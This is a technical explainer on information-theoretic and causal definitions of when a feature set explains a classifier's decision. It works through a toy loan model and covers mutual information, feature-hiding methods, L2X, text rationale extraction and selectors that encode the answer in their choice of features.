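# Information-theoretic and causal definitions of when a set of features explains a model's decision

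## The question, the terms and a worked loan example

In machine learning, a classifier takes in a list of features, such as the answers on a loan form or the pixels of a scan, and returns a decision. The large models now in use hold far too many parameters for anyone to follow the route from input to decision by reading them. A common substitute is to explain one decision at a time, by pointing to a few features and saying that the decision rested on these. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) has produced dozens of tools that do this. Some give every feature a score and others pick out a group directly, but a list of scores turns into a group as soon as someone draws a line under the top few. That group is the feature set, and the procedure that picks one for each input is the selector. (The features can also be internal ones: a handful of a neural network's own units,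 say.)

Many tools for explaining a model's decision come with no definition of when a set of features explains it. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) complain that popular methods exist only as algorithms, with no formal problem behind them, so each method ends up defining the thing it looks for. One of their examples is LIME, which fits a simple additive model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. LIME was introduced without a definition of which features would be correct to highlight, so nobody can tell whether a surprising explanation is wrong.

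Formal definitions of when a set of features explains a model's decision come from information theory, logic, the study of causation and the theory of interactive proofs, and they can disagree about the same decision. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on software that explains itself, defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a member of some target group to understand the matter at hand. This requires both correctness and understanding, but the formal definitions deal only with correctness and leave out human psychology. In *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) also hope that people will understand the explanations, but set that hope aside as something mathematics cannot capture.

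### Two applicants and one rule

A toy bank's loan model receives four yes-or-no facts about each applicant, coded as 1 or 0: e (employed), i (income passes the bank's threshold), s (savings pass) and p (the postcode is on a certain list). Across applicants, e, i and s are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The value of p always equals i, because everyone with a passing income lives in the listed district and nobody else does. The model does not use p. It approves employed applicants whose income passes (e = 1 and i = 1) and unemployed applicants whose savings pass (e = 0 and s = 1), and rejects everyone else.

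| e | i | s | p | Decision | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | Ben |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | Ana |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | approve | |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | |

Under the rule, Ana got her loan because she is employed and her income passes. Her savings fail, but savings matter only for people without jobs, and the postcode doesn't matter for anyone. The explanation needs both features. The applicant in the sixth row also has a passing income, but the bank refused him, and it refused two employed people whose incomes fail. So the sensible answer for Ana is the feature set {e, i}, and a definition that returns anything else needs a justification.

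Ben's file differs from Ana's only in the savings. The model approves him by the same route, and the same explanation seems right, but Ben would have got the loan even without a job. A definition based on what would have happened if a feature had been different can therefore treat the two cases differently, even though the model handled them alike.

The bank's rule closely resembles a test case from *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024). That case also uses three fair bits, one of which decides which of the other two sets the label, but the label copies the chosen bit only 90% of the time. The loan version drops the noise and adds the postcode. The paper also distinguishes between two parts of an explanation, the values of the chosen features and the mask, which is the list of which features are shown and which are hidden. For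 Ana, the values are e = 1 and i = 1, and the mask is "e and i shown, s and p hidden". A selector can reveal the decision through its choice of mask, which is called encoding.

The eight rows of the table are the on-data inputs, meaning those that can occur. Four bits allow sixteen combinations. The other eight are off-data inputs, in which the postcode disagrees with the income. No applicant has such a combination, so it arises only when someone edits a file. The model still returns a decision for each of these inputs.

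### Uncertainty in bits

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, worked out how to measure information for engineers who had to send messages over noisy channels. His central quantity, entropy, measures how uncertain one is about something before learning it. The recipe is to multiply each outcome's probability by its base-2 logarithm, add up the results and flip the sign. The bank approves four of its eight equally likely kinds of applicant, so for its decision the sum is

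−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

No feature set can provide more than this one bit of information about the decision. The entropy is lower when one outcome is more likely than the other. If a bank approved nine applicants in ten, there would be only about 0.47 bits to explain, because "approve" would already be a good guess.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one learns something else. Suppose a clerk glances at a fair yes-or-no decision and passes it on, and gets it right nine times in ten whichever way it went. After hearing him, one is left with a 90% chance of one answer and a 10% chance of the other:

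−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the number of bits by which the clerk's report cut the uncertainty:

1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

If the clerk tossed a coin instead of looking, the mutual information would be zero, and if he never made a mistake it would be the full bit. Replacing the clerk with a feature set gives a candidate definition of explanation, in which good features carry a lot of information about the decision. A closely related measure is precision, the probability that an input sharing the shown feature values gets the same decision.

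Both quantities are harder to determine than they sound because of the phrase "after one learns". Someone who learns only some of the features does not know the rest, and a model cannot take "not known" as an input.

### Three ways to hide a feature

The bank's model needs a value in every box it reads. Nobody can hand it e and p and leave i and s blank, so anyone who wants to know what a few features contribute has to put something in the place of the others. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 existing explanation methods that rest on some simulated removal of features, with about a dozen different stand-ins among them. Three of these matter most. One can set the hidden features to a fixed baseline, such as zero. One can draw their values from the overall distribution, as if copying them from the file of a random applicant. Or one can draw them given the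 shown features, copying only from applicants who match on what is shown. (The literature often calls the second way "marginal" or "interventional", and the third "conditional" or "observational".)

Suppose the proposed feature set for Ana is her job and postcode, so e = 1 and p = 1 are shown, while i and s are hidden. We write x_S for the shown values and f for the model.

| Stand-in for the hidden features | What gets computed | The model's answer for Ana |
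|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline r, here all zeros | f(x_S, r) | refuse |
| Drawn from the overall distribution | average of f(x_S, random hidden values) | approve on some draws, refuse on others |
| Drawn given the shown features | average of f over inputs that match x_S | approve on every draw |

The model, the applicant and the feature set are the same in all three rows. The answers differ because the postcode and the income are linked. The first two ways ignore the link and can produce a person with p = 1 and i = 0, who does not exist. The third keeps the link, so the postcode still carries information about the hidden income. Covert and colleagues explain that the second and third ways coincide if the features are independent, and that a baseline set to the average values agrees with both if the model is also linear. They add that this pair of assumptions rarely holds in practice.

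Each stand-in has its own problem. A baseline has to represent absence, but often no value does. For the bank, s = 0 means "savings fail", which is a fact about a person rather than missing information. In images, zero usually means black, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that scores computed against a zero baseline confuse "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". The choice of filling can also determine which explanation method looks best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) studies deletion tests, which remove the supposedly important features first and measure how the model's output falls. For a linear model, methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value are optimal when the gaps are filled with zeros, while uniform noise favours methods that rank features by the weights alone. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*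 (2025) ran similar tests on medical images, filling the gaps with the image's average, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, or the average of healthy scans. The results depended on the filling, and nothing showed which filling was right, so the paper rejects such tests as a measure of quality in its setting.

Drawing from the overall distribution creates impossible inputs. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers, but notes that someone who only wants to trace a model's decision boundary may not mind them. However, the model is extrapolating on such inputs, which can produce strange results. *Interactive Classification 1*, a blog post on formal approaches to explanation, describes a test on a photograph of a bird with a plain black wing. An optimiser searched for the pixels that would best preserve the "bird" verdict when random values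 replaced the rest. The mask it found outlined a bird's head on the wing, where the photograph had none.

Drawing the hidden features given the shown ones has the best mathematical justification. Covert and colleagues prove that it is the only way to extend a model to partial inputs that obeys the laws of probability under the real data distribution. It is also the hardest method to carry out, because it requires the distribution of the hidden features for every possible choice of shown ones. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) works around this by taking hidden values from the training cases that are closest on the shown features. Even a perfect version has the same problem as the example of Ana's postcode. *Interactive Classification 1* describes a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them. If only the boat is shown and a generator trained on the same photographs fills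 in the rest, the generator puts the water back. The classifier then outputs "boat" because of the water, but the boat gets the credit.

Covert and colleagues compared 30 combinations of removal and scoring rules on a census task that uses 12 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Replacing hidden features with default values or uniformly random values gave explanations quite unlike the rest. Drawing hidden values from the overall distribution gave much the same results as approximations to drawing them given the shown features. The gap between these last two methods can therefore be small on ordinary data, but it is large where features are strongly linked, so a careful user would want to check. One method is easily substituted for the other, as in the well-known tool SHAP, whose original definition draws hidden values given the shown ones but whose software by default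 draws them from the overall distribution.

### Explaining the data or explaining the model

A second choice, easily confused with the first, is whether to measure a feature set against the true outcome or the model's decision. Suppose the bank also records whether each borrower repaid. The same formula then gives the feature set's mutual information with repayment, which describes the borrowers, or with the model's decision, which describes the model. Covert and colleagues list both versions and show that they coincide when the model is optimal, meaning that its output gives the true probability of each label. Real models only approximate this, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses. Wolf and colleagues explain the model's output and keep it separate from the true target. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) defines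 mutual information and precision on the true class. In the loan example, the thing to explain is always the model's decision.

In a small example from Haufe and colleagues, Y is the label, X₂ is noise unrelated to it, and the other feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model adds the two features and recovers Y exactly. Its arithmetic depends on X₂, with a weight of 1, but X₂ alone carries no information about the label or the model's output. A feature that the model uses only to remove noise from another is called a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues suggest that age can be a suppressor in a medical model, by correcting a blood pressure reading for what is normal at that age. A doctor who sees "age" highlighted could easily conclude, wrongly, that age predicts the disease.

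In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied how the two choices interact. They used Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for an outcome among players, here the features. On health survey data from 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they replaced hidden features with values drawn from the overall distribution, body mass index got no credit, as one would hope. When they instead drew those values conditional on the shown features, it got some, because it is correlated with features the model uses.

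Chen and colleagues think that whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose, and they give two cases. In the first, a model predicted defaults on real loans, and hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. Their predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the overall distribution. In the second, the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Drawing the hidden features given the shown ones recovered more of those 40 genes. The loan test somewhat favours overall-distribution hiding, because it scores a ranking by editing features without moving the ones linked to them, and overall-distribution hiding makes the same sort of edit. The purpose still matters, though, because a rejected applicant cares about this bank's model, while a biologist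 cares about the disease and would readily use a different model.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) draws from the overall distribution by default and separately examines what changes under the alternative, which may be the practical solution.

In the bank's records, p equals i for every applicant, so no statistic computed from real applicants and their decisions can tell them apart. If "employed and income passes" is the right explanation of Ana's decision and "employed and lives in the listed district" is the wrong one, the difference must come from outside those records, either from reading the rule or from testing the model on invented applicants.

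### Where an adversary can get in

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone is honest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this assumption is wrong for most of the situations in which the law might require an explanation. A company that builds a skin cancer detector and the doctors who use it want the same thing, but a customer turned down by a bank wants grounds to contest the decision, and the bank, which supplies the explanation, would prefer that the customer had none.

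Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sort the known attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or the explaining function. In the loan example, an attack could target any of these three.

No real applicant has a postcode that disagrees with their income, so the bank that builds the model can choose any output for the eight off-data inputs where the two disagree without changing any customer's decision. But two of the three ways of hiding features run the model on such inputs.

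A dishonest selector can mislead people even when the model is sound. It could tell Ana that she got the loan because of her job and postcode, and nobody could disprove this from the bank's records. One response is to design the procedure with dishonest selectors in mind. In the Merlin-Arthur game of Wäldchen and colleagues, an honest selector and a hostile one both send features to a classifier that receives no other input.

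The last way to manipulate an explanation is to change the input. Baniecki and Biecek describe imperceptible edits to a photograph that leave the model's prediction as "dog" but completely change the explanation. Ana's file is too small for an invisible edit, but changing her postcode to 0 has a similar effect. The model still approves her loan because it doesn't use the postcode. But if we now show e and p and draw the hidden values from matching applicants, all of those applicants have failing incomes, and the model refuses every one of them.

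Any definition of when a feature set explains a decision faces two tests. The first is whether someone can measure it on a real model with the data and computing time they have. The second is whether a good result still means anything if the builder, the selector or the person who filled in the form was trying to mislead.

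## Mutual information between the features and the decision

Information theory suggests a simple definition of a good explanation: fix a budget of k features, then pick the ones that carry the most information about the decision. In symbols, the task is

maximise I(X_S; Y), with at most k features in S,

where S is the feature set, X_S the values of its features, Y the model's decision and I the mutual information. The definition needs the budget because showing everyone one more feature can never reduce the information. Without a limit, the complete file would always come out on top.

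### What the bank's features are worth

The bank has eight kinds of applicant. Three of the four kinds whose income passes get the loan, as does one of the four whose income fails. Knowing the income therefore lets someone guess the decision with 75% confidence and reduces the uncertainty about it from 1 bit to 0.811 bits. The mutual information between income and the decision is the difference, 0.189 bits. For employment it is zero, because half of the employed and half of the unemployed get the loan.

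| Features shown for every applicant | Information about the decision, in bits |
|---|---|
| e | 0 |
| i, or p, or s | 0.189 |
| i and p | 0.189 |
| e and i | 0.5 |
| e and p | 0.5 |
| e and s | 0.5 |
| i and s | 0.5 |
| all four | 1 |

Employment alone has zero mutual information with the decision, but adding it to income raises the total from 0.189 to 0.5. Employment determines which of the other two features the model uses, so it is informative only when at least one of them is also known. Scoring the features one at a time would rank employment last, even though the model uses it for every applicant.

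People score features one at a time because searching for the best subset is computationally intractable, as *MINERVA* (2025), a paper on selecting features with neural networks, notes. Many methods instead look for features that are individually relevant and overlap little with each other. In the bank example, such a method, if limited to two features, would choose savings and either income or the postcode, and leave out employment. Research on language models uses the same shortcut. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes internal features that a second network extracts from a language model's activations, ranks them by their individual mutual information with a label for hallucinated answers, and keeps the highest-ranked. This may work well for detecting hallucinations, but it would drop an internal feature that behaved like employment.

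A different problem is that the postcode always matches the income, so the pair {e, p} scores exactly as high as {e, i}.

No single pair of features gives more than half a bit of information about the decision, but a selector can choose a different pair for each applicant. If it shows {e, i} for employed applicants and {e, s} for the rest, the two features shown always determine the decision, and the mutual information rises to the full bit.

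### An average and a single decision

Mutual information is an average over all applicants, while Ana wants to know about one decision. The version for a single case compares the probability of the actual decision after seeing the features with its probability before. If Ana's explanation is her income alone, the probability of approval goes from 0.5 to 0.75, and she gets log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.585 bits. For the applicant in the sixth row, whom the bank refused despite his passing income, the same explanation gives log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1 bit, because it made the true decision harder to guess. Three applicants like Ana for every one like him give

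¾ × 0.585 − ¼ × 1 = 0.189 bits,

and the failing incomes mirror this exactly. The half bit for {e, i} is an average of the same kind. Every employed applicant gets a full bit, every unemployed one gets nothing, and nobody gets half a bit. So a good average can hide a group of people whose explanations are useless or misleading.

### Learning to Explain

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version that picks features separately for each input. Its method, L2X, trains a neural network to select them. The objective is the same as above, except that S now depends on the input.

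The mutual information is I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S). No selector can change the entropy H(Y), which depends only on the data and the model. The selector therefore maximises the mutual information by making the decision as predictable as possible from the features it shows, which means maximising the average of log P(Y | X_S).

Computing P(Y | X_S) means drawing the hidden features given the shown ones, which is impractical for a realistic model, so L2X puts a second network in its place. This guesser receives the shown features, with zeros everywhere else, and outputs a probability Q for each possible decision. The replacement rests on an inequality:

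average of log P(Y | X_S) ≥ average of log Q(Y | X_S).

The two sides are equal only if Q matches the true probabilities. The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound because one varies Q to raise it. A bad guesser makes the features look less informative than they are. The same guesser has to work for every subset, and there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 words from a 400-word review.

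The next obstacle is that a feature is either in or out. Neural networks learn by following the slope of a score as their parameters change a little, and an all-or-nothing choice has no slope. L2X therefore trains with a soft choice. The selector gives feature i a log-probability log p_i, the method adds random noise G_i drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and the feature gets the weight

C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ).

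At the low temperature that Chen and colleagues used, τ = 0.1, nearly all the weight tends to land on one feature. L2X draws k such sets of weights and keeps each feature's largest weight. The result is close to a mask of ones and zeros, with at most k ones (fewer if two draws land on the same feature). L2X multiplies the input by this soft mask and passes the product to the guesser.

L2X trains both networks together on unlabelled inputs, with the model's output probabilities as the target, so it explains the model rather than the true labels. The trained selector scores every feature of a new input in one run, and the top k features are the explanation. LIME and the sampling version of SHAP need thousands of runs of the original model for each input, so L2X takes much less computation per input once trained.

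Chen and colleagues prove that, for each individual input x, the best unrestricted selector picks the set that minimises the model's average of log 1/P(Y | x_S). This is the number of bits needed to send the decision to someone who has already seen the chosen features. For Ana, {e, i} and {e, p} both reduce this number to zero, while {e, s} leaves one bit. For Ben, the same two pairs reach zero, and so do {i, s} and {p, s}, because everyone whose income and savings both pass gets the loan. Only one of these four tied pairs contains the two features that the rule used to approve him.

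The experiments suggest that L2X finds joint effects. In one synthetic test, the label depended on the product of two features, neither of which was informative alone, and L2X tied with SHAP and DeepLIFT for the best result. In another, the first feature determined which group of other features mattered, much as employment does at the bank, and L2X did better than every other method tested.

Chen and colleagues gave a film-review classifier only the ten words that L2X had picked, with the rest set to zero. The classifier made the same decision as before on over 90% of reviews. People who saw only those words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, slightly more than people who read the whole review (83.3%). For handwritten 3s and 8s, keeping four of the 49 image patches preserved the decision for 95.8% of images. Because the test replaces the removed features with zeros, it measures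 the model's response to artificial inputs and not the mutual information itself.

The user also has to choose k. With k = 3, Ana's explanation has a spare place, and savings or the postcode can fill it without changing the score. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, criticise L2X and its relatives for relying on a preset k and for explaining only one class at a time. Their method uses the same lower bound to generate useful altered copies of the input. A simple additive model then learns from these copies how much each feature counts for each class.

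### Information for a particular reader

L2X gives every reader the same explanation of a decision. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, argue that an explanation should make the decision less surprising to its reader, and that this depends on what the reader already knows. They summarise the reader's prior understanding of a case as U and maximise the conditional mutual information I(X_S; Y | U), which measures only the information about Y that the features add to U.

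In the bank example, income gives 0.189 bits of information about the decision to someone who knows nothing else about the applicant, and 0.5 bits to someone who already knows whether the applicant has a job. It gives no information to someone who knows the postcode, even though income is the real reason for the decision, because the postcode already determines income.

Jung and Nardelli work out the case where the features follow a normal distribution and both the model and the reader's summary are linear. The problem then becomes a regression that looks for at most k features that, together with the summary, best predict the model's output. The Lasso, a standard regression method, can solve it if the features are only weakly correlated with each other and with the summary. Readers have to supply a summary for each case in a training set. The demonstration predicts the brightness of a pixel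 in an aerial photograph of Helsinki, and it uses the average brightness of the surrounding area in place of a summary from an actual reader.

An explanation's score depends heavily on the choice of U. Ana knows her file, and the file determines the decision, so if U is the whole file, no uncertainty is left and every explanation scores zero, even though Ana may have no idea how the bank decides. The formula assumes a reader who already knows how files relate to decisions and lacks only some of the facts. To describe Ana properly, U would have to be something like her guess at the outcome. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) builds on the same idea but changes the model instead of the explanation, training it so that its predictions have low entropy given the user's signal. Such a model is easier to anticipate, though part of the gain may come from telling people what they expected.

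### Proxies in text rationales

Research on text has dealt with the proxy problem at length. The feature set is a rationale, a short extract from a document, and the usual set-up dates from work by Lei and colleagues in 2016. An extractor picks some words, a predictor receives only those words, and the two are trained together to predict the label. Penalties keep the extract short and discourage scattered words. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of log 1/Q for the correct label, so it optimises the same bound as L2X. This objective is known as the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. Unlike in L2X, the target is normally the true label, so the rationale describes the data. The predictor is also the model itself, so the model receives no words outside the extract.

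Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) use beer reviews to show what goes wrong in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* The label rates a beer's appearance, but the reviews also discuss taste, and good breweries tend to do well on both. In their toy version, the brewery is good or bad with equal probability, appearance and taste each match it 90% of the time, and the label matches the appearance 90% of the time. A beer that tastes good then has a good label with probability 0.756. Taste therefore has about 0.20 bits of mutual information with the label, compared with 0.53 for appearance.

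Words about appearance would score higher than words about taste here. But an extractor that starts by selecting irrelevant words improves its score by moving towards either topic, so it can get stuck on taste. One could add a penalty for suspected proxies, but its weight is hard to set. If the weight is too small, the extractor still moves towards the proxies. If it is too large, irrelevant words score as well as the right ones.

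Their alternative scores what is left after the rationale has gone. If X₋Z is the text without the rationale Z, the extractor maximises

D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X₋Z) ),

a measure of how far the label probabilities shift when Z disappears. They call this maximising the remaining discrepancy (MRD). Removing the remarks on taste changes nothing, because the remarks on appearance are still there and taste adds no information once one has them. Removing irrelevant words changes nothing either. Only removing the remarks on appearance moves the probabilities, so proxies and noise both score zero and the extractor has just one direction in which to improve.

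The researchers tested MRD on three sets of beer reviews and three of hotel reviews, with extracts of about 10%, 20% and 30% of the text. They used the F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, to measure how closely the extracts matched the words that people had marked. With 10% extracts, plain MMI scored 60.0 on beer appearance and MRD scored 65.7. On aroma, the scores were 43.5 and 68.1. MRD's largest gain over the best competing method was 10.4 points. It came first in 17 of the 18 settings, sometimes by only a tenth of a point, and lost to a method called NIR on hotel cleanliness with 10% extracts.

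MRD's predictor learns from full texts and from what remains after the rationale is removed. It no longer sees the rationale by itself, so MRD cannot guarantee that other words have no influence on the prediction. The argument for MRD also assumes that the label probabilities change when the real cause is removed, which fails if the proxy is a perfect copy. Removing Ana's income from her file leaves the decision certain, because the postcode still reveals her income. Income therefore scores zero, as the postcode does, and the pairs {e, i}, {e, p} and even {i, p} tie at one bit.

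A 2025 successor abandons both criteria. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, point out that mutual information gives diminishing returns. In "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to identify a positive review, so an extractor that has found one half gains little from adding the other. They took the words that people had marked in beer reviews and swapped a share of them for random words from the same text. Once more than about 60% of the marked words were in place, accuracy and cross-entropy improved only slowly. (Features can also do the reverse, as employment and income do at the bank, where the pair is worth more than the sum of its parts.)

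Their replacement, N2R, rewards the extractor for choosing words that produce a long vector inside the predictor, on the theory that a network responds strongly to what it has learned to use. With extracts of about 15%, the overlap on beer appearance rose from 66.5 under MMI to 72.7 under N2R, and to 75.2 when the two were combined. The combination works better because mutual information guides the search clearly at the start, when the extractor has found little, and vector length guides it later. But vector length does not measure information, and a predictor that has learned to rely on taste should also respond strongly to taste.

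These alternatives have not replaced the original. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still trains its extractor and predictor jointly on cross-entropy. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) applies mutual information to the reasoning a language model writes while checking a claim. It groups the reasoning steps into types, such as judging how reliable a source is, and scores each type by its joint mutual information with the verdict.

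The proxy problem has carried over too. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports comparable mutual information for facial expressions and for superficial visual features in RAVDESS, a dataset of acted emotions, and concludes that mutual information alone cannot separate the two. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that written reasoning that produced an answer and written reasoning that the model made up afterwards can give the observed data exactly the same likelihood. No score based on those likelihoods can then distinguish them, so telling them apart requires an intervention.

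### How well anyone can measure it

In the bank example, every value can be calculated from eight rows. For real models, mutual information has to be estimated from samples, which is still hard when there are many features. The standard methods either estimate the probability distributions or train a network to tell real pairs of values from shuffled ones. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, so that it learned to estimate mutual information directly from a sample. They focused on small samples of 10 to 500 cases, with 2 to 32 dimensions.

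MIST's error was about ten times lower than that of KSG, a widely used nearest-neighbour method, on families of distributions seen in training, and about five times lower on new ones. But with 300 to 500 cases from new families, its mean squared error was still 8.8, or a root-mean-square error of about 3 on true values that ran up to 40. Gritsai and colleagues recommend compressing anything above 32 dimensions first, and even a small image of a digit has 784 pixels. They also warn that discrete or highly structured data may cause trouble, and a 400-word review is both. MIST also fails some consistency checks, including one based on the rule that processing data cannot add information, so it would be risky to train a selector against it.

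Estimating mutual information is easier for explanations than these figures suggest, because a yes-or-no decision holds at most one bit, and many estimators do worst when the true value is large. A predictor can also replace a general-purpose estimator. Suppose the decision has an entropy of 1 bit and a predictor that sees only a fixed set of features reaches a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits on a large set of new cases. Sampling error aside, those features carry at least 0.6 bits about the decision, however many dimensions they have. This method gives only a lower bound. If the predictor does badly, the features may be uninformative or the predictor may be weak, so it is much harder to show that a feature set leaves out information about the decision.

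That calculation assumes a fixed set of features. When a selector chooses them, the choice itself can create a correlation with the label. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) had an extractor pick 10% of the words in beer reviews without rewarding it for accuracy, so its picks were essentially random. A predictor trained on the selected words reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, reached only about 58% on the same words, which suggests that they contained little real opinion. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so some of its accuracy probably came from memorisation.

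Their theoretical point does not depend on that experiment. Words can be independent of the label in the full data and still correlate with it in the extracts, because the correlation in the extracts is conditional on the extractor. In one of their examples, the extractor picks a full stop from a positive review, and the predictor learns to associate full stops with positive reviews. The mutual information between extract and label can then be high, although full stops have nothing to do with beer. To correct this, they train an attacker to find words that push the predictor towards the wrong class, and then train the predictor to treat those words as uninformative. In the tests published with N2R, this raised the overlap with human-marked words from 66.5 to 67.1 on beer appearance and from 65.8 to 67.6 on aroma.

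## When the choice of features gives away the answer

If an extractor picks full stops from positive reviews and other tokens from negative ones, the predictor can infer the label from which tokens it receives, whatever they mean. Any selector that sees the whole input can encode the decision this way, because it can compute the decision first and then choose features to match.

Suppose a selector at the bank shows the employment box for every applicant the model approves and shows nothing for those it refuses. Employment alone has zero mutual information with the decision, but anyone who knows the selector's rule can tell the decision with certainty from whether the box is visible. The mask therefore carries the full bit of information about the decision. Puli and colleagues give a medical version, in which a selector shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when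 a cold is likely.

### A digit from one pixel

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that L2X, which trains its selector and guesser together, learns such codes without anyone intending it. The paper trained L2X on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and let the selector reveal only one pixel per image. The guesser still identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given every pixel. The same single pixels were then given to a separate network that had been trained on randomly chosen pixels and so had not learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

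A lemma in the same paper explains why one pixel is enough. It assumes that the input fully determines the class, that there are no more classes than features, and that training penalises every extra feature shown. Under these assumptions, the best solution never shows more than one feature. With D features, D masks show exactly one feature and one mask shows none, so there are D + 1 masks, enough to give each class its own. The selector can classify the input and choose the mask for that class, and the guesser can identify the class from the mask alone. Predictions are then perfect, and showing more features would only add to the penalty. A digit image with 784 pixels has 785 such masks for ten classes.

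The code can also transmit uncertainty, since each mask can stand for a different set of class probabilities. Even with at most two selected pixels, there are 307,721 possible masks.

The lemma describes the optimum, which training does not always reach. INVASE, a relative of L2X that also learns how many features to show, reached 93.1% with its own guesser and 50.3% with the separate network, so the pixels it selected contained some real information. On the task of detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, L2X fell from 75.0% with its own guesser to 54.0% with the separate network.

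### Control-flow features

Some codes are harder to spot. A control-flow feature determines which other features matter, as employment does in the bank example. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal troponin level makes a heart scan the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful.

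The bank's selector could show the guesser income for employed applicants and savings for everyone else, and never show employment. The guesser can then infer job status from which feature is shown, and the value of that feature always matches the decision. The second lemma of Jethani and colleagues generalises this. If the label comes from a decision tree whose branches end in different feature sets, and training penalises extra features, the best solution leaves out the control-flow features, which determine the branch, because the set shown already identifies it.

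This is less absurd than the single pixel, because income is part of the reason for Ana's loan. But "her income passes" leaves out the fact that made her income count, and the refused applicant in the sixth row also has a passing income.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets in which the sign of an eleventh feature determines which of two formulas applies. L2X selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, although it mattered in every case.

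*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proves a related result that does not require the branches to use different feature sets. If a feature matters only through the range its value falls in, the selector can hide the feature whenever the value is in the most common range, and the predictor can learn that a hidden feature means that range. At the bank, the selector would show employment status only for unemployed applicants. When there are two equally common ranges, the selector can hide the feature half the time without reducing accuracy. In the paper's tests on the same kind of data, INVASE showed the eleventh feature in about 51% of cases.

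### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues turned these examples into a definition. Let S be a feature set, a the values shown, and E_S a yes-or-no variable that is 1 if the selector chose exactly S for this input. The selector encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, the decision Y still depends on E_S once the values are known. For those explanations,

P(Y | x_S = a, E_S = 1) ≠ P(Y | x_S = a).

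One selector shows income for employed applicants and savings for everyone else. Its explanation for Ana is i = 1, meaning that her income passes. Among all applicants with a passing income, 75% get the loan. That share is 100% for those whose income the selector shows and 50% for the rest. The selector's choice of income therefore gives information about the decision that the income value alone does not.

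Puli and colleagues prove that a selector encodes only if the shown values leave it uncertain whether the selector would choose this set, and the choice changes the probabilities of the decision. A selector that shows {e, i} for the employed and {e, s} for everyone else does not encode, because the value of e reveals which set it would choose. A selector that chooses by coin toss does not encode either, because the toss is unrelated to the decision. A selector that always shows the same features also cannot encode. In all three cases, the explanation predicts the decision exactly as well as its values do.

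The definition also covers a subtler case, an example in which some film reviews describe a terrible day and then a film that was either good or "not great". A selector detects "not great" but shows the word "terrible", because it usually signals a bad review more strongly. The word "terrible" points to the right label even though it describes the day rather than the film.

Encoding can occur even when no selector is trained to cooperate with a guesser. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model, a network that weights its inputs before combining them, that predicts as well as possible on its data. Explaining this model by the feature with the highest attention weight gives an encoding explanation, because a feature that never appears in the explanation determines which feature gets the highest weight.

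### Removal tests miss the code

A popular way to check an explanation is to remove the supposedly important features and test how well a classifier does without them. ROAR (Remove and Retrain) masks these features in every input and trains a new classifier on the rest. The worse the new classifier does, the better the explanation scores. FRESH, in the form that Puli and colleagues analyse, deletes the features instead of masking them.

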